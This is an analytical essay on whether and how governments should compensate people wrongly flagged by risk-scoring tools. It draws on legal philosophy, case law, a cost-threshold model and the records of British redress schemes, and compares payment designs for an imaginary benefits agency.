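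## The theory: who should bear the cost of errors, and how payment changes the use of a tool

Automatic payment could reach most of the 49,500 honest people whom the imaginary benefits agency flagged. It is less obvious that the agency owes them compensation if its tool was lawful and its staff were careful. Philosophers and courts have debated much the same question in cases of broken windows and damaged docks. The answer also affects how the agency uses its tool, because compensation makes each wrong flag more expensive.

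### Owing money without having done wrong

Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, imagines a backpacker caught in a blizzard who breaks into a locked cabin, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. The backpacker is justified, but almost everyone would agree that the owner should get compensation. Feinberg explains why using the philosopher Judith Thomson's distinction between infringing a right, which means acting against it, and violating a right, which means acting against it wrongly. The backpacker infringes the owner's property right without violating it, and the infringement is enough for the backpacker to owe compensation.

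An agency that stops an honest woman's benefit on good statistical grounds is arguably in the same position. It may have made the right decision with the information it had, but it protected public money at her expense.

One could reply that she had a right to payments only while the agency had no reasonable suspicion, so the agency infringed no right. Feinberg considers a similar reply about the cabin and rejects it because it doesn't explain why the backpacker owes the owner compensation and not just sympathy. His argument works for the cabin, where the duty to compensate is obvious, but it is circular for the benefit, because it assumes a duty that people dispute.

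The Supreme Court of Minnesota reached a similar result after a real storm, in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910). In November 1905 the steamship Reynolds had finished unloading at a dock in Duluth, but the wind was too strong for it to leave. The crew kept it tied up and replaced each rope that broke, while the waves threw the ship against the dock and did US$500 of damage. The majority found that the crew had acted prudently, but the shipowner still had to pay because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the expense of the dock. If the storm had disabled the ship and thrown it against the dock, the owner would have owed nothing.

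An agency that sets a threshold is more like the crew than the storm. It can estimate beforehand how many honest people it will flag, and it goes ahead because it values the savings more. A software fault that no reasonable test would have found is closer to the storm. The argument for compensation is therefore stronger for errors an agency expects than for errors it doesn't foresee.

Two judges dissented, arguing that someone who builds a dock and contracts with ships accepts the risk of storms. An agency could likewise argue that people who claim benefits accept that it will check them. This argument is convincing when the check is a phone call or a form, but much less so when it leaves someone without income for months, especially as few people on benefits could choose to do without them. It doesn't apply at all to a man the police arrest because he looks like somebody else.

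Christie (2006), in *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*, objects that philosophers have read far too much into the case. The storm endangered property but apparently not the crew, so the judgment can't establish what people owe when they damage property to save a life. Christie thinks they owe nothing, and that the weight of legal authority supports this. If so, the backpacker may leave without paying. This objection hardly helps the agency, because a tool that detects fraud protects money, but it would help a police force that uses a tool to prevent killings.

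The argument is also weaker for a refused loan. A lender usually has no duty to lend, so turning down an honest applicant may infringe no right. She has a better claim if the lender records her as a fraudster and shares that record with others.

### Sharing a public burden

French law offers another reason to pay. If the state acts for everyone's benefit and a few people suffer a loss, the public should share that loss even if nobody was at fault. In 1938 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, awarded compensation on this basis to La Fleurette, a dairy company whose product a new law had banned. Paying €300 to everyone the imaginary benefits agency wrongly flagged would cost €14.85 million, or about €1.50 for each of ten million taxpayers.

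The harm has to be "special and abnormal", according to the University of Texas School of Law's *Conseil d'Etat*, a digest of French cases. Losing an income for months is probably abnormal, while filling in a form is not. The harm is less clearly special, meaning that it falls on a limited number of people. A court might accept this for one family but hesitate over 49,500. Taken literally, this second requirement weakens each person's claim as the tool harms more people, which would make it a poor rule for mass automation. A court could avoid the problem by comparing the people flagged with the 95% of honest recipients whom the agency left alone.

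In 1998 the same court held that harm was not special and abnormal when the claimant had been fully aware that the authorities might make the decision. An agency could try to exploit this ruling by warning every applicant about its checks.

Honest recipients rarely all run the same 5% risk of a wrong flag, so they don't necessarily share the burden fairly, even though they all benefit from a system with less fraud. For example, the Dutch student finance agency's home visits fell disproportionately on students with a non-European migration background, who did not get a larger share of the savings.

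Neither argument proves that compensation is the best use of public money. Levinson (2000), in *Making Government Pay*, calls the usual philosophical justifications for government compensation contestable and incomplete at best. A government with €14.85 million to spend might do more good by raising benefits for its poorest citizens. That is a strong objection to paying people for minor inconvenience, but a weaker one to paying someone who lost her home because of a wrong flag, since the state caused her need.

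### How payment moves the threshold

Compensation can also be justified by its effect on the agency, whatever the agency owes. Let *p* be the chance that a flag on a particular person is right, *B* the agency's gain from a right flag, *c* the cost of acting on any flag, *H* the harm that a wrong flag does, and *r* the share of that harm the agency ends up paying. Acting on a flag is worthwhile for the agency when the expected gain exceeds the expected cost:

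*pB* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*rH*

Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > (*c* + *rH*) / (*B* + *rH*)

Suppose a right flag saves €10,000, acting on a flag costs €200 and a wrong flag does €5,000 of harm.

| Share of harm the agency pays (*r*) | Threshold | Wrong flags per right flag at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 49 |
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 14 |
| 0.5 | 21.6% | 3.6 |
| 1 | 34.7% | 1.9 |

Suppose that flagging a person costs an agency €200, catching a fraud saves it €10,000, and each honest person flagged suffers €5,000 of harm. If the agency pays no compensation, it breaks even on flags that are 98% likely to be wrong. Flagging 1,000 people who each have a 5% chance of committing fraud would save it €500,000 and cost it €200,000, for a gain of €300,000, while the 950 honest people would suffer €4.75 million of harm. Compensating them for a tenth of that harm would cost the agency €475,000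 and turn its gain into a loss of €175,000.

The first tenth has a large effect because it rules out the cases where the harm is most out of proportion to the savings. But it is still far too little to stop the agency from flagging people with a 20% chance of committing fraud, even though flagging 1,000 of them saves €2 million and does €4 million of harm.

*r* depends on both how many wrongly flagged people get paid and how much each receives. If an agency offers full compensation but only 9% of people claim it, the median rate in the Federal Trade Commission's study of class actions, *r* is 0.09 and the threshold is 6.2%. If it posts cheques and 67% of people cash them, the threshold rises to 26.6%. Requiring a claim form therefore reduces both what people receive and the agency's incentive to avoid errors. HMRC's compensation for suspended child benefit works out at about 23 pence for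 each claimant it had confirmed as eligible. Even if the average harm was only £63, the same as the average award, *r* was below 0.004.

An agency that has to pay can also respond by doing less harm. Suppose it waits to hear from the claimant before suspending benefits, which raises *c* to €300 and lowers *H* to €500. Even if it compensates every wrongly flagged person in full, its threshold is only 7.6%. It can go on checking many people because a wrong check now does them little harm. This may be the most useful effect of compensation, but it isn't available to an agency that can only choose whether to flag someone.

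The formula assumes that *p* is accurate and that somebody finds out which flags were wrong, but an agency that has to pay for its errors has a reason not to look for them. It uses one figure for harm, although the same suspended payment may annoy one family and get another evicted. It also leaves out anyone the agency doesn't flag, including people deterred from fraud and honest people too afraid of an accusation to claim. Finally, a threshold that balances total gains and harms can still place most of the harm on one group.

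### Do governments respond to the bill?

A firm that has to pay for harm makes less profit. Levinson objects that governments respond to political incentives, not market ones. A minister loses no money when the treasury pays compensation, and may win votes by being tough on fraud.

Several cases fit this objection. The Australian government that agreed to compensate Robodebt's victims was not the one that had run the scheme, and a fund shared by Florida's sheriffs paid for the Pasco County settlement. Penalties for late decisions did not make the Dutch compensation organisation meet its deadlines, though it may have lacked the staff. HMRC, by contrast, improved its checks after paying almost no compensation, but newspapers, auditors and members of parliament were watching it.

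None of these cases involved a payment from the agency's own budget soon after the error. The objection also depends on officials treating compensation differently from other money. If they care half as much about every euro as a firm would, *B*, *c* and *rH* all halve and the threshold stays the same. The threshold falls only if officials count the savings from catching fraud but ignore the cost of mistakes. HMRC's business case for using travel data shows that at least one agency does count savings. The people who approve such a business case would find the cost of mistakes harder to ignore if it had to include compensation.

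Compensation can also hurt officials politically, because money spent on claims can't be spent on things that voters like. This probably affects a town more than a national government. If officials give a euro of compensation a fifth of the weight they give a euro of savings, full compensation has the same effect as an *r* of 0.2. The threshold is then 10.9%, which is well below 34.7% but five times what it would be without payment.

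Small governments may also overreact to the risk of large payouts. In a discussion of compensation for restrictions on property, Serkin (2006) argues that local governments avoid risk, so the prospect of a large judgment may stop them from acting when they should. Serkin would therefore reduce the compensation they owe. For risk tools, making the cost predictable might be better. A town that expects 200 wrong flags a year can budget €60,000 for payments of €300 each, but a single lawsuit for several hundred thousand euros could come in any year or never.

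Serkin also proposes that local governments pay for the harm they cause their neighbours. If repeated visits from deputies drove someone on the Pasco County list into the next county, and he committed a burglary there, the sheriff's figures would improve even though nobody was safer. *B* in the formula would then be too high, and compensating the person flagged would not correct it.

### Errors that nobody can show

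A man whom a court detains as dangerous cannot prove that he would have done no harm. Researchers face a related difficulty, the selective labels problem, because the decision about a person determines whether anyone can observe the outcome. Courts see only what released defendants do, and lenders see only whether people who received loans repay them.

Suppose 500 defendants have the same risk score. Judges release 400, of whom 80 (20%) commit an offence before trial. The 100 in jail might have been more dangerous than those released, if the judges noticed threats that the tool did not record, or less dangerous, if the judges were prejudiced against them. The rate for the whole group could be anything from 16%, if none of the 100 would have offended, to 36%, if all of them would have.

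Researchers can narrow this range if courts assign cases to judges at random. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of every 100 defendants, of whom 10 offend, and a lenient judge releases 90, of whom 16 offend. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, the 20 additional people include the six additional offenders, a rate of 30%. Researchers learn nothing about the ten people both judges would detain. A detained man in the group of 20 also can't show that he is one of the 14 who would not have offended.

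Officials can detain someone harmless without much fear of criticism, because nothing happens afterwards to reveal the mistake. If they release someone who then commits a serious crime, everyone can see that they were wrong. Compensation that depends on proving that a detention was mistaken would not correct this imbalance.

### Paying people who are not convicted, or paying everyone a share

The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes for public use. In *Liberty Takings*, Manns (2005) applies the same idea to people jailed before trial, arguing that compensation would reduce the distorted incentives in bail hearings and plea bargaining. Manns accepts that this is harder to justify than payment for land, because a detained person was under reasonable suspicion and the law allowed the detention. But the law can require people to pay for damage even when they acted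 lawfully and prudently, as it did with the shipowner in Minnesota.

Compensation can give an innocent defendant a reason to refuse a plea deal. Suppose an innocent man has spent 40 days in jail, and the prosecutor offers him a 40-day sentence if he pleads guilty. If he accepts, he can go home that day. If he refuses and is not convicted, he would receive at least €3,000 at the German rate of €75 for each day of detention. But the payment could also backfire if the prosecutor's office had to fund it, because the prosecutor would then gain from getting a conviction, even if only for something minor.

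Paying only those who are not convicted also uses the wrong test, because a trial decides what somebody did, while the court detained him for what he might do. An alternative is to pay every detained person (1 − *p*)*H*, the harm of detention multiplied by the chance that he would not have offended if released. The table compares the two methods for 100 detained people, each with a *p* of 0.3. It assumes that courts later convict 60 of them, and that those 60 would have been no more likely than the others to offend if released.

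| | Pay *H* to everyone not convicted | Pay 0.7*H* to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| People paid | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless people who get nothing | 42 | 0 |
| Would-be offenders who get paid | 12 | 30 |
| Total cost | 40*H* | 70*H* |

About 70 of the 100 would have done nothing, so the harm they suffered totals 70*H*. Proportional payment produces the right total, but each harmless person receives 30% too little, and the other 30 receive money for harm that, on this view, needs no compensation. In reality, convicted defendants are probably more likely to offend than acquitted ones, which would make the first method look better than it does here.

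Many convicted people also get something back already, because every US jurisdiction deducts pretrial jail time from the sentence. People who are acquitted don't benefit from this, since they have no sentence to shorten. Ferzan, in *The Trouble with Time Served*, calls the practice perverse and argues that it harms the innocent.

Proportional payment costs the state (1 − *p*)*H* per person, exactly what it would expect to pay if it could identify the harmless people and compensate them in full. The threshold is therefore the same as with an *r* of 1, but nobody has to prove anything. With the figures for the benefits agency, acting on someone with a *p* of 0.3 brings an expected gain of €3,000 and costs €3,700, so the agency would leave that person alone.

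But the authority that pays also supplies *p*. If it reports 0.5 when the true figure is 0.3, it saves 0.2*H* per person, and the selective labels problem makes the exaggeration hard to detect. An outside body would therefore have to estimate the risk, for instance by comparing strict and lenient judges. Proportional payment is also a bad fit for loans, because people who don't want to borrow could apply in the hope of being refused and paid. This is less of a problem with detention, since few people would try to get into jail for the money.

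The method also assumes that the state owes nothing to the 30 people who would have offended. Feinberg, following Thomson, thinks we owe compensation for killing someone who threatens us through no fault of their own, but not for killing an attacker in self-defence. A man who would have committed a robbery next month fits neither description. He hasn't attacked anyone, and he might have changed his mind.

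*Dangerous Defendants* (Mayson, 2018) gives a further reason to compensate him, which is that there is no clear constitutional, moral or practical distinction between a defendant and an equally dangerous person who is not facing charges. *The Peter Parker Problem* (Ball, 2020) agrees that custody does not change the risk a person poses. If his neighbour is just as dangerous and remains free, the detained man bears a burden for public safety that others like him do not. By the French reasoning about public burdens, all 100 people would then have a claim to *H*, and the total would rise from 70*H* to 100*H*.

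Counting the harm to everyone also changes the threshold to (*c* + *rH*) / *B*. With the benefits agency's figures and full payment, it rises from 34.7% to 52%. The right threshold therefore depends partly on a moral judgement about people who would have offended, and better data can't settle that judgement.

### What a month of liberty is worth

Each of these payments requires a value for *H*. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson asked people to compare jail with being the victim of a crime, which avoided putting a price on jail. For example, they asked whether people would rather spend a month in jail or be burgled.

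| Time in jail | Crime the median respondent considered equally bad |
|---|---|
| One day | Burglary |
| Three days | Robbery |
| One month | Aggravated assault |

Answers were very consistent across race, gender and social class, and people who had been in jail or been victims of crime answered much like everyone else. Stevenson and Mayson also cite a validation study of COMPAS, a widely used risk tool, in which 2.5% of the highest-risk defendants were arrested for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 such people for a month to prevent one of these arrests. By the median respondent's valuation, jailing them does as much harm as 40 aggravated assaults.

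If a month in jail is as bad as the assault it might prevent, *H* equals *B*. Stevenson and Mayson count the harm to everyone detained, which makes the threshold 100% even before administrative costs. The threshold is 50% if only the harm to people who would have done nothing is counted. They conclude that no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detention on these terms.

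The 2.5% is probably too low, since many violent offences never lead to an arrest and the figure covers only defendants who were free to offend. But even if the true rate were four times as high, a court would have to jail ten people to prevent one offence. The survey is the weaker part of the argument because respondents compared imagined experiences. Someone who fears losing a job may also rate a day in jail very differently from someone who has no job. The method leaves out public fear of crime and the cost of running jails, although Stevenson and Mayson do not expect including them to change the main result.

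Few people would agree to a burglary in exchange for €75, so if the survey is even roughly right, Germany's daily payment covers only a small part of the harm. Even so, paying that amount to everyone in jail awaiting trial in the United States, almost 500,000 people on a typical day in 2017, would cost about €14 billion a year. That cost might persuade some counties to release more people. Others might treat it as the price of detention and think they owed nothing more once they had paid, which is a reason to let people challenge their detention whether or not they accept the money.

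## Costs and speed of redress designs at large scale

If an agency owes 49,500 people €1,000 each, it needs a process that costs far less than €1,000 per person. Britain's Post Office schemes spent about ten times that amount on lawyers alone for each person they paid. Fixed sums made those schemes faster. An agency could probably do better by re-examining its own flags and paying people without waiting for a claim, if its re-checks are good.

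### How long the British schemes take

By February 2026, seven British schemes had paid about £3.5 billion of an expected £14.9 billion, according to the National Audit Office. Four of them compensate subpostmasters. This table gives the average number of working days that subpostmasters in three of those schemes waited for their final payment, as of January 2026:

| Scheme | Fixed sum | Full assessment |
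|---|---|---|
| Shortfall scheme | 95 | 247 |
| Group lawsuit scheme | 24 | 147 |
| Convictions scheme | 81 | None completed |

People with simple losses are more likely to choose the fixed sum, so the method of payment may not account for the whole difference. The figures also leave out much of the wait. In the group lawsuit scheme, they count only from the day the government has a complete claim. Counting from registration, the National Audit Office found an average of 224 working days for a fixed sum and 521, about two years, for an assessment. The 224 days probably overstate how long a fixed sum takes, because the scheme had been open for ten months before it offered one.

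The Post Office's shortfall scheme opened in May 2020 but paid nobody until March 2021. The Post Office had expected a few hundred claims but received several times as many, and it could not afford to pay them until the government agreed to cover the cost. A scheme for LGBT veterans whom the armed forces had dismissed or mistreated made its first payments after 15 weeks, starting with people who were terminally ill.

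The veterans' scheme has both kinds of payment. Those dismissed for their sexuality or gender identity get a fixed £50,000, while an independent panel awards up to £20,000 (£9,700 on average so far) for harm such as harassment or invasive investigations. By January 2026, officials had decided 75% of applications for the fixed payment but 33% of those for the discretionary one. The panel started five months late, which explains part of the gap, but it also needed 38 meetings to review 384 cases, about ten per meeting. If one in ten of the honest people flagged by the imaginary benefits agency claimed, the panel would need about 490 meetings at that pace to hear all 4,950 cases.

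### What goes to lawyers

By the end of March 2026, running the Post Office schemes had cost £124.9 million in legal fees, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 31 March 2026* (2026). Claimants' lawyers and experts had received another £51.3 million. The department's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 March 2026* (2026) puts the number of people paid at just over 12,000. That is roughly £10,000 per recipient for the schemes' lawyers and £4,000 for the claimants' lawyers and experts, excluding officials' salaries.

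| Scheme | Lawyers running the scheme, as a share of compensation | Claimants' lawyers and experts, as a share of compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall scheme | 9% | 1% |
| Group lawsuit scheme | 5% | 9% |
| Overturned convictions scheme (closed in 2025) | 26% | 10% |
| Convictions scheme | Under 1% | 6% |
| All schemes, including two new ones | 8% | 3% |

The two convictions schemes are comparable because both compensate people whose convictions were quashed, and both came to offer £600,000. The older one began without a fixed sum and involved long arguments with claimants' representatives about how to value losses. The newer one offered the fixed sum from the start, and everyone it had finished paying by January 2026 had taken it. Its cost is low partly because the older scheme had already established how much to pay for a wrongful conviction. Its cost share may also rise once it has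 to assess somebody's losses.

Legal fees add to the cost of redress even when there is little to dispute. In the convictions scheme, the government pays a claimant's lawyer £30,000 for supporting a fixed-sum claim. That is a tolerable 5% of the award, but even the £1,200 paid in the shortfall scheme for advice on an assessed offer would exceed a payment of €1,000.

Leaving lawyers out can also cost claimants money. Shaila Pal, who directs a university law clinic, told the Committee of Public Accounts that awards of around £11,000 can rise to around £80,000 with legal help (*Government compensation schemes*, 2026, the committee's follow-up to the audit). People with large losses are more likely to look for a lawyer and to find one, so lawyers can't account for the whole difference. But where the award depends partly on how well a claim is argued, people who can't argue theirs well will receive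 less. A fixed sum avoids this but ignores real differences in loss.

Redress schemes also spend money handling claims they don't pay. By January 2026, the Windrush scheme for long-settled immigrants had concluded 9,224 claims and paid 3,148, so it handled almost three for each one it paid. Claimants had also asked for a review of 3,192 claims, some of which then went to a second review.

### A permanent redress body

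Part of the expense comes from designing each scheme from scratch. The Home Office told auditors in 2021 that it had found no clear precedent for the Windrush scheme, although British governments had run compensation schemes for decades. In its 2024 review, the National Audit Office asked the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government departments, to set up a centre of expertise by the end of that year and to consider a permanent body to run future schemes.

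The public inquiry into the Post Office scandal went further, recommending in July 2025 that the government create such a body as soon as reasonably possible (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read*, 2025). In its *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025), the Department for Business and Trade accepted nearly all the other recommendations but "acknowledged" this one, promising a substantive statement by summer 2026. In September 2026 the Committee of Public Accounts reported that no statement had appeared and that there was still no permanent central team.

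Departments disagree about whether a single body should run redress schemes. The Home Office told the committee that, on balance, the body that caused the harm should also put it right. The Department for Business and Trade said that letting the Post Office run the shortfall scheme had, in retrospect, been a mistake. The Cabinet Office worried that one body could not build schemes tailored to very different groups of victims. That concern is reasonable for infected blood and wrongful convictions, which have little in common, but much weaker for wrong flags, because cases of stopped benefits are much alike from year to year.

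Independence can also slow a scheme down. The group lawsuit scheme received only 51 full claims in its first ten months, partly because the department running it underestimated how long the Post Office would take to supply information about people's losses. A separate body would need direct access to an agency's records. It would also need to be set up in advance, because creating one takes 18 months on average and requires an act of Parliament.

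The inquiry's proposal has a larger gap for people wrongly flagged by risk tools. The proposed body would act "when called upon to do so" and only for people wronged by public bodies. A minister may call on it after a scandal, but is unlikely to do so for 2,000 people misjudged by an otherwise accurate tool, and the body could not help a customer rejected by a private lender. To help these people, it would need a standing duty to handle a defined type of error, as Britain's compensation scheme for injured soldiers has.

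### Three designs for the imaginary agency

The imaginary benefits agency wrongly flags 49,500 people and rightly flags 9,000. Suppose each wrong flag causes a loss of €1,000 and the agency can choose between three designs:

- **Individual assessment.** A tenth of the wrongly flagged people claim, and each claim costs €1,500 to handle.
- **Flat rate with a light check.** Of all the people flagged, rightly or wrongly, 40% claim €1,000. Each claim costs €100 to handle, and the check catches half of the claimants who were rightly flagged.
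- **Automatic payment.** The agency re-checks every flag and sends €1,000 to everyone it clears. A re-check takes an hour of staff time at €60, and each payment costs €20.

These inputs are illustrative. The €1,500 is close to what the Dutch student finance agency expects to spend per person on administering its damages payments, while the Robodebt settlement budgets about A$455 per registered person. The last row of the table assumes that all running costs are for staff time at €60 an hour and that each employee works 1,600 hours a year.

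| | Individual assessment | Flat rate | Automatic payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged people paid | 4,950 | 19,800 | 49,500 |
| Rightly flagged people paid | 0 | 1,800 | 0 |
| Total payments | €4.95 million | €21.6 million | €49.5 million |
| Running cost | €7.4 million | €2.3 million | €4.5 million |
| Running cost per wrongly flagged person paid | €1,500 | €118 | €91 |
| Time for 40 staff to finish | 23 months | 7 months | 14 months |

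Running the automatic design costs €1 million for making the payments and €3.5 million for the re-checks. Its results are a best case because they assume every re-check is correct. The flat rate finishes sooner, but only because 60% of victims never claim.

Individual assessment performs badly on every measure except total spending. It costs €12.4 million including the payments, compared with €23.9 million for the flat rate and €54 million for automatic payment. A finance ministry that looks only at the total would prefer the design that leaves 44,550 people uncompensated. Their losses exist under every design, but the total counts only the part the state covers.

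The comparison also leaves out the distress that claiming can cause. In a survey of 572 people with experience of British compensation schemes, 76% told the Committee of Public Accounts that the process was distressing or retraumatising. Organisations that support victims distributed the survey, and most respondents had been through the infected blood scheme, so the percentage would probably be much lower among people claiming compensation for a stopped benefit. But people who are paid without having to apply avoid the process.

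### Where the ranking changes

The price of a re-check largely decides whether automatic payment is cheaper than the flat rate.

| Cost of one re-check | Running cost of automatic payment | Per wrongly flagged person paid |
|---|---|---|
| €20 | €2.2 million | €44 |
| €60 | €4.5 million | €91 |
| €100 | €6.8 million | €138 |

Above about €83 per re-check, the flat rate costs less per victim, though it still reaches far fewer of them.

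The quality of the re-check matters more, because automatic payment reaches more victims than the flat rate only if the re-check clears over 40% of the people wrongly flagged. HMRC's payroll check automatically restored 5,327 child benefit payments, about 37% of the claimants HMRC has since confirmed as eligible. An agency that relied only on such a check would pay around 18,300 people, fewer than the 19,800 paid under the flat rate. But if the agency matched records first, at €1 per person, and had staff re-check only the remaining flags, the running cost would fall from €4.5 million to about €3.5 million without leaving anyone out.

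For small payments, the agency could save money by skipping the re-checks and paying everyone it flagged. With payments of €1,000, the re-checks prevent €9 million from going to people who were rightly flagged. With payments of €300, they save only €2.7 million and cost €3.5 million. The two methods cost the same at about €370. But voters may dislike compensating people who were rightly flagged, and the agency needs the re-checks anyway to identify which decisions to reverse. The calculation also assumes that the tool was wrong about most of the people it flagged. If it was right about 85% of them, most of the money would go to people who were rightly flagged.

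The least realistic assumption is that everybody loses €1,000. If 1% of the wrongly flagged people had lost €50,000 each, a payment of €1,000 would leave those 495 people about €24 million short in total. Assessing their claims individually would cost around €740,000, even at €1,500 each. Automatic payment therefore works best as a first payment that people can keep while they claim for a larger loss. The Windrush scheme similarly pays £10,000 as soon as a claimant has shown some harm, and assesses the rest later.

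### What automatic payment needs

Opt-out redress already exists in financial services. After firms gave bad advice to members of the British Steel pension scheme, only a small proportion of those eligible complained, so the regulator required the firms to identify everyone affected. A British scheme for policyholders of the insurer Equitable Life paid 932,805 people a total of £1.1 billion, an average of about £1,180, according to the National Audit Office. It reached 90% of those eligible, leaving roughly 100,000 people unpaid. Insurers have records of their policyholders, but an agency can identify the people it flagged only if it keeps a record of them.

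The log would have to contain the date of each flag, the version of the tool, the data behind the flag, what the agency did and how much money it withheld. Missing records delay even fixed-sum payments. In the Post Office's shortfall scheme, simple fixed-sum claims took 55 working days on average, while fixed-sum claims without evidence of a loss took 143. The Ministry of Defence says it can't contact every eligible veteran because its service records are too fragmented, and one record it did find ran to more than 1,500 pages.

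People also need to be told about the flag, even if they don't have to apply for the money. Otherwise a woman whom the re-check wrongly fails to clear won't know there is anything to contest, and one who lost her home won't know she can ask for more. The notice can also ask people to confirm their address and bank details. Letters have brought people forward before. The Post Office sent 19,700 letters about its new fixed-sum offer between October and December 2024. Eligible claims to the shortfall scheme rose from 4,267 at the end of October 2024 to 12,463 by the end of January 2026, although the offer and later letters also contributed.

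Somebody outside the agency should then repeat a random sample of the re-checks, covering both people who were cleared and people who were not. Suppose the re-check clears 90% of the wrongly flagged people and mistakenly clears 10% of the rightly flagged ones. Of the 13,050 people left uncleared, 4,950 (38%) have done nothing wrong, yet the agency could easily treat the re-check as proof of their guilt. Sampling the people who were cleared is just as necessary, because the Dutch childcare programme reviewed only its proposed rejections and is now accused of mistakenly paying thousands of people.

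Finally, the agency needs legal power to pay without a claim. Britain's finance ministry has accepted flat-rate payments that exceed some people's losses when a flat rate saves enough on administration. But schemes without their own legislation can generally spend money for only two years, so Parliament had to pass an act to keep the group lawsuit scheme open. The payments also need an exemption from benefit rules, as the Robodebt payments did, and perhaps from tax. The government had to top up payments from the shortfall scheme because the scheme had not at first allowed for tax. A single permanent law could settle these points for all wrong flags.

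### AI on both sides of a claim

Software that drafts appeals and claims already exists, including tools that help American patients challenge their insurers. There is little evidence yet of how it affects compensation schemes, but the Windrush scheme had a sudden rise in claims for another reason. In January 2023 it received a record 322 claims after a social media campaign unconnected with the Home Office encouraged a wide audience to apply. Many of the applicants met none of the criteria. The backlog peaked at 2,257 cases in March. The Home Office then moved staff from citizenship casework and increased the number of cases it finished from 210 in April to 370 in June.

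Software that makes claiming easy for everyone could have the same effect permanently. If it raised the share of victims who claim from 10% to 30%, individual assessment by the imaginary agency would cost €22 million to run instead of €7.4 million, and its 40 staff would need almost six years to finish. The increase would benefit victims, who have a right to the money, only if the agency could keep up.

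An agency can also use software to assess claims. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service received 1.3 million complaints about payment protection insurance, which banks had sold to many borrowers who did not need it. The ombudsman built a tool in six weeks to help staff decide similar cases, but it still had to grow from about 1,000 to about 4,000 people. The National Audit Office gives no figures for the tool's accuracy or for how much time it saved. The tool predates today's language models, which could do much more of the reading and sorting.

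An AI system would have to cut the cost of an individual assessment by 92%, from €1,500 to €118, to match the flat rate's running cost per victim. That is conceivable when the evidence is already in the agency's files, but less likely when someone has to obtain medical records or establish why a business failed. Similarly, if AI reduced the cost of a re-check from €60 to €10, the running cost of automatic payment would fall to about €1.6 million, or €32 per victim.

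Automatic payment would also help prevent fraud if AI makes false claims easy to produce. British officials already worry that organised criminals will target compensation schemes, and every scheme checks claimants' identities. A flat-rate scheme with light checks would be an obvious target because a convincing claim in a flagged person's name could be enough to get paid. Nobody can invent a claim when an agency pays the people in its own log through accounts it already uses, though criminals could still try to change somebody's bank details.

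The greatest danger is that the review repeats the original error. Suppose half of the 49,500 wrong flags come from false records, and the software that re-checks them relies on the same records. It will miss all 24,750 of those people. Even if it clears 90% of the others, it will clear only 45% of the victims overall, barely more than the flat rate would reach. A test on ordinary recipients would not reveal this, since most of them have no false record.

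HMRC's payroll check was useful because its data came from a different source than the travel data. An AI system trained on past compensation decisions could also repeat errors that favoured claimants. If the Dutch programme had trained such a system on its own files, it would have learned to treat a missing letter as proof of bias and applied that mistake to every new case.

Australia's scheme for income apportionment debts limits one of these risks by letting software approve applications but never refuse them. This protects people from a second wrong accusation, but taxpayers still bear the cost of mistaken approvals, so an agency that copies the scheme still needs the random sample. The people who repeat those checks should gather new evidence, for instance by telephoning the person or asking an employer, because they will repeat the file's errors if they only reread it.
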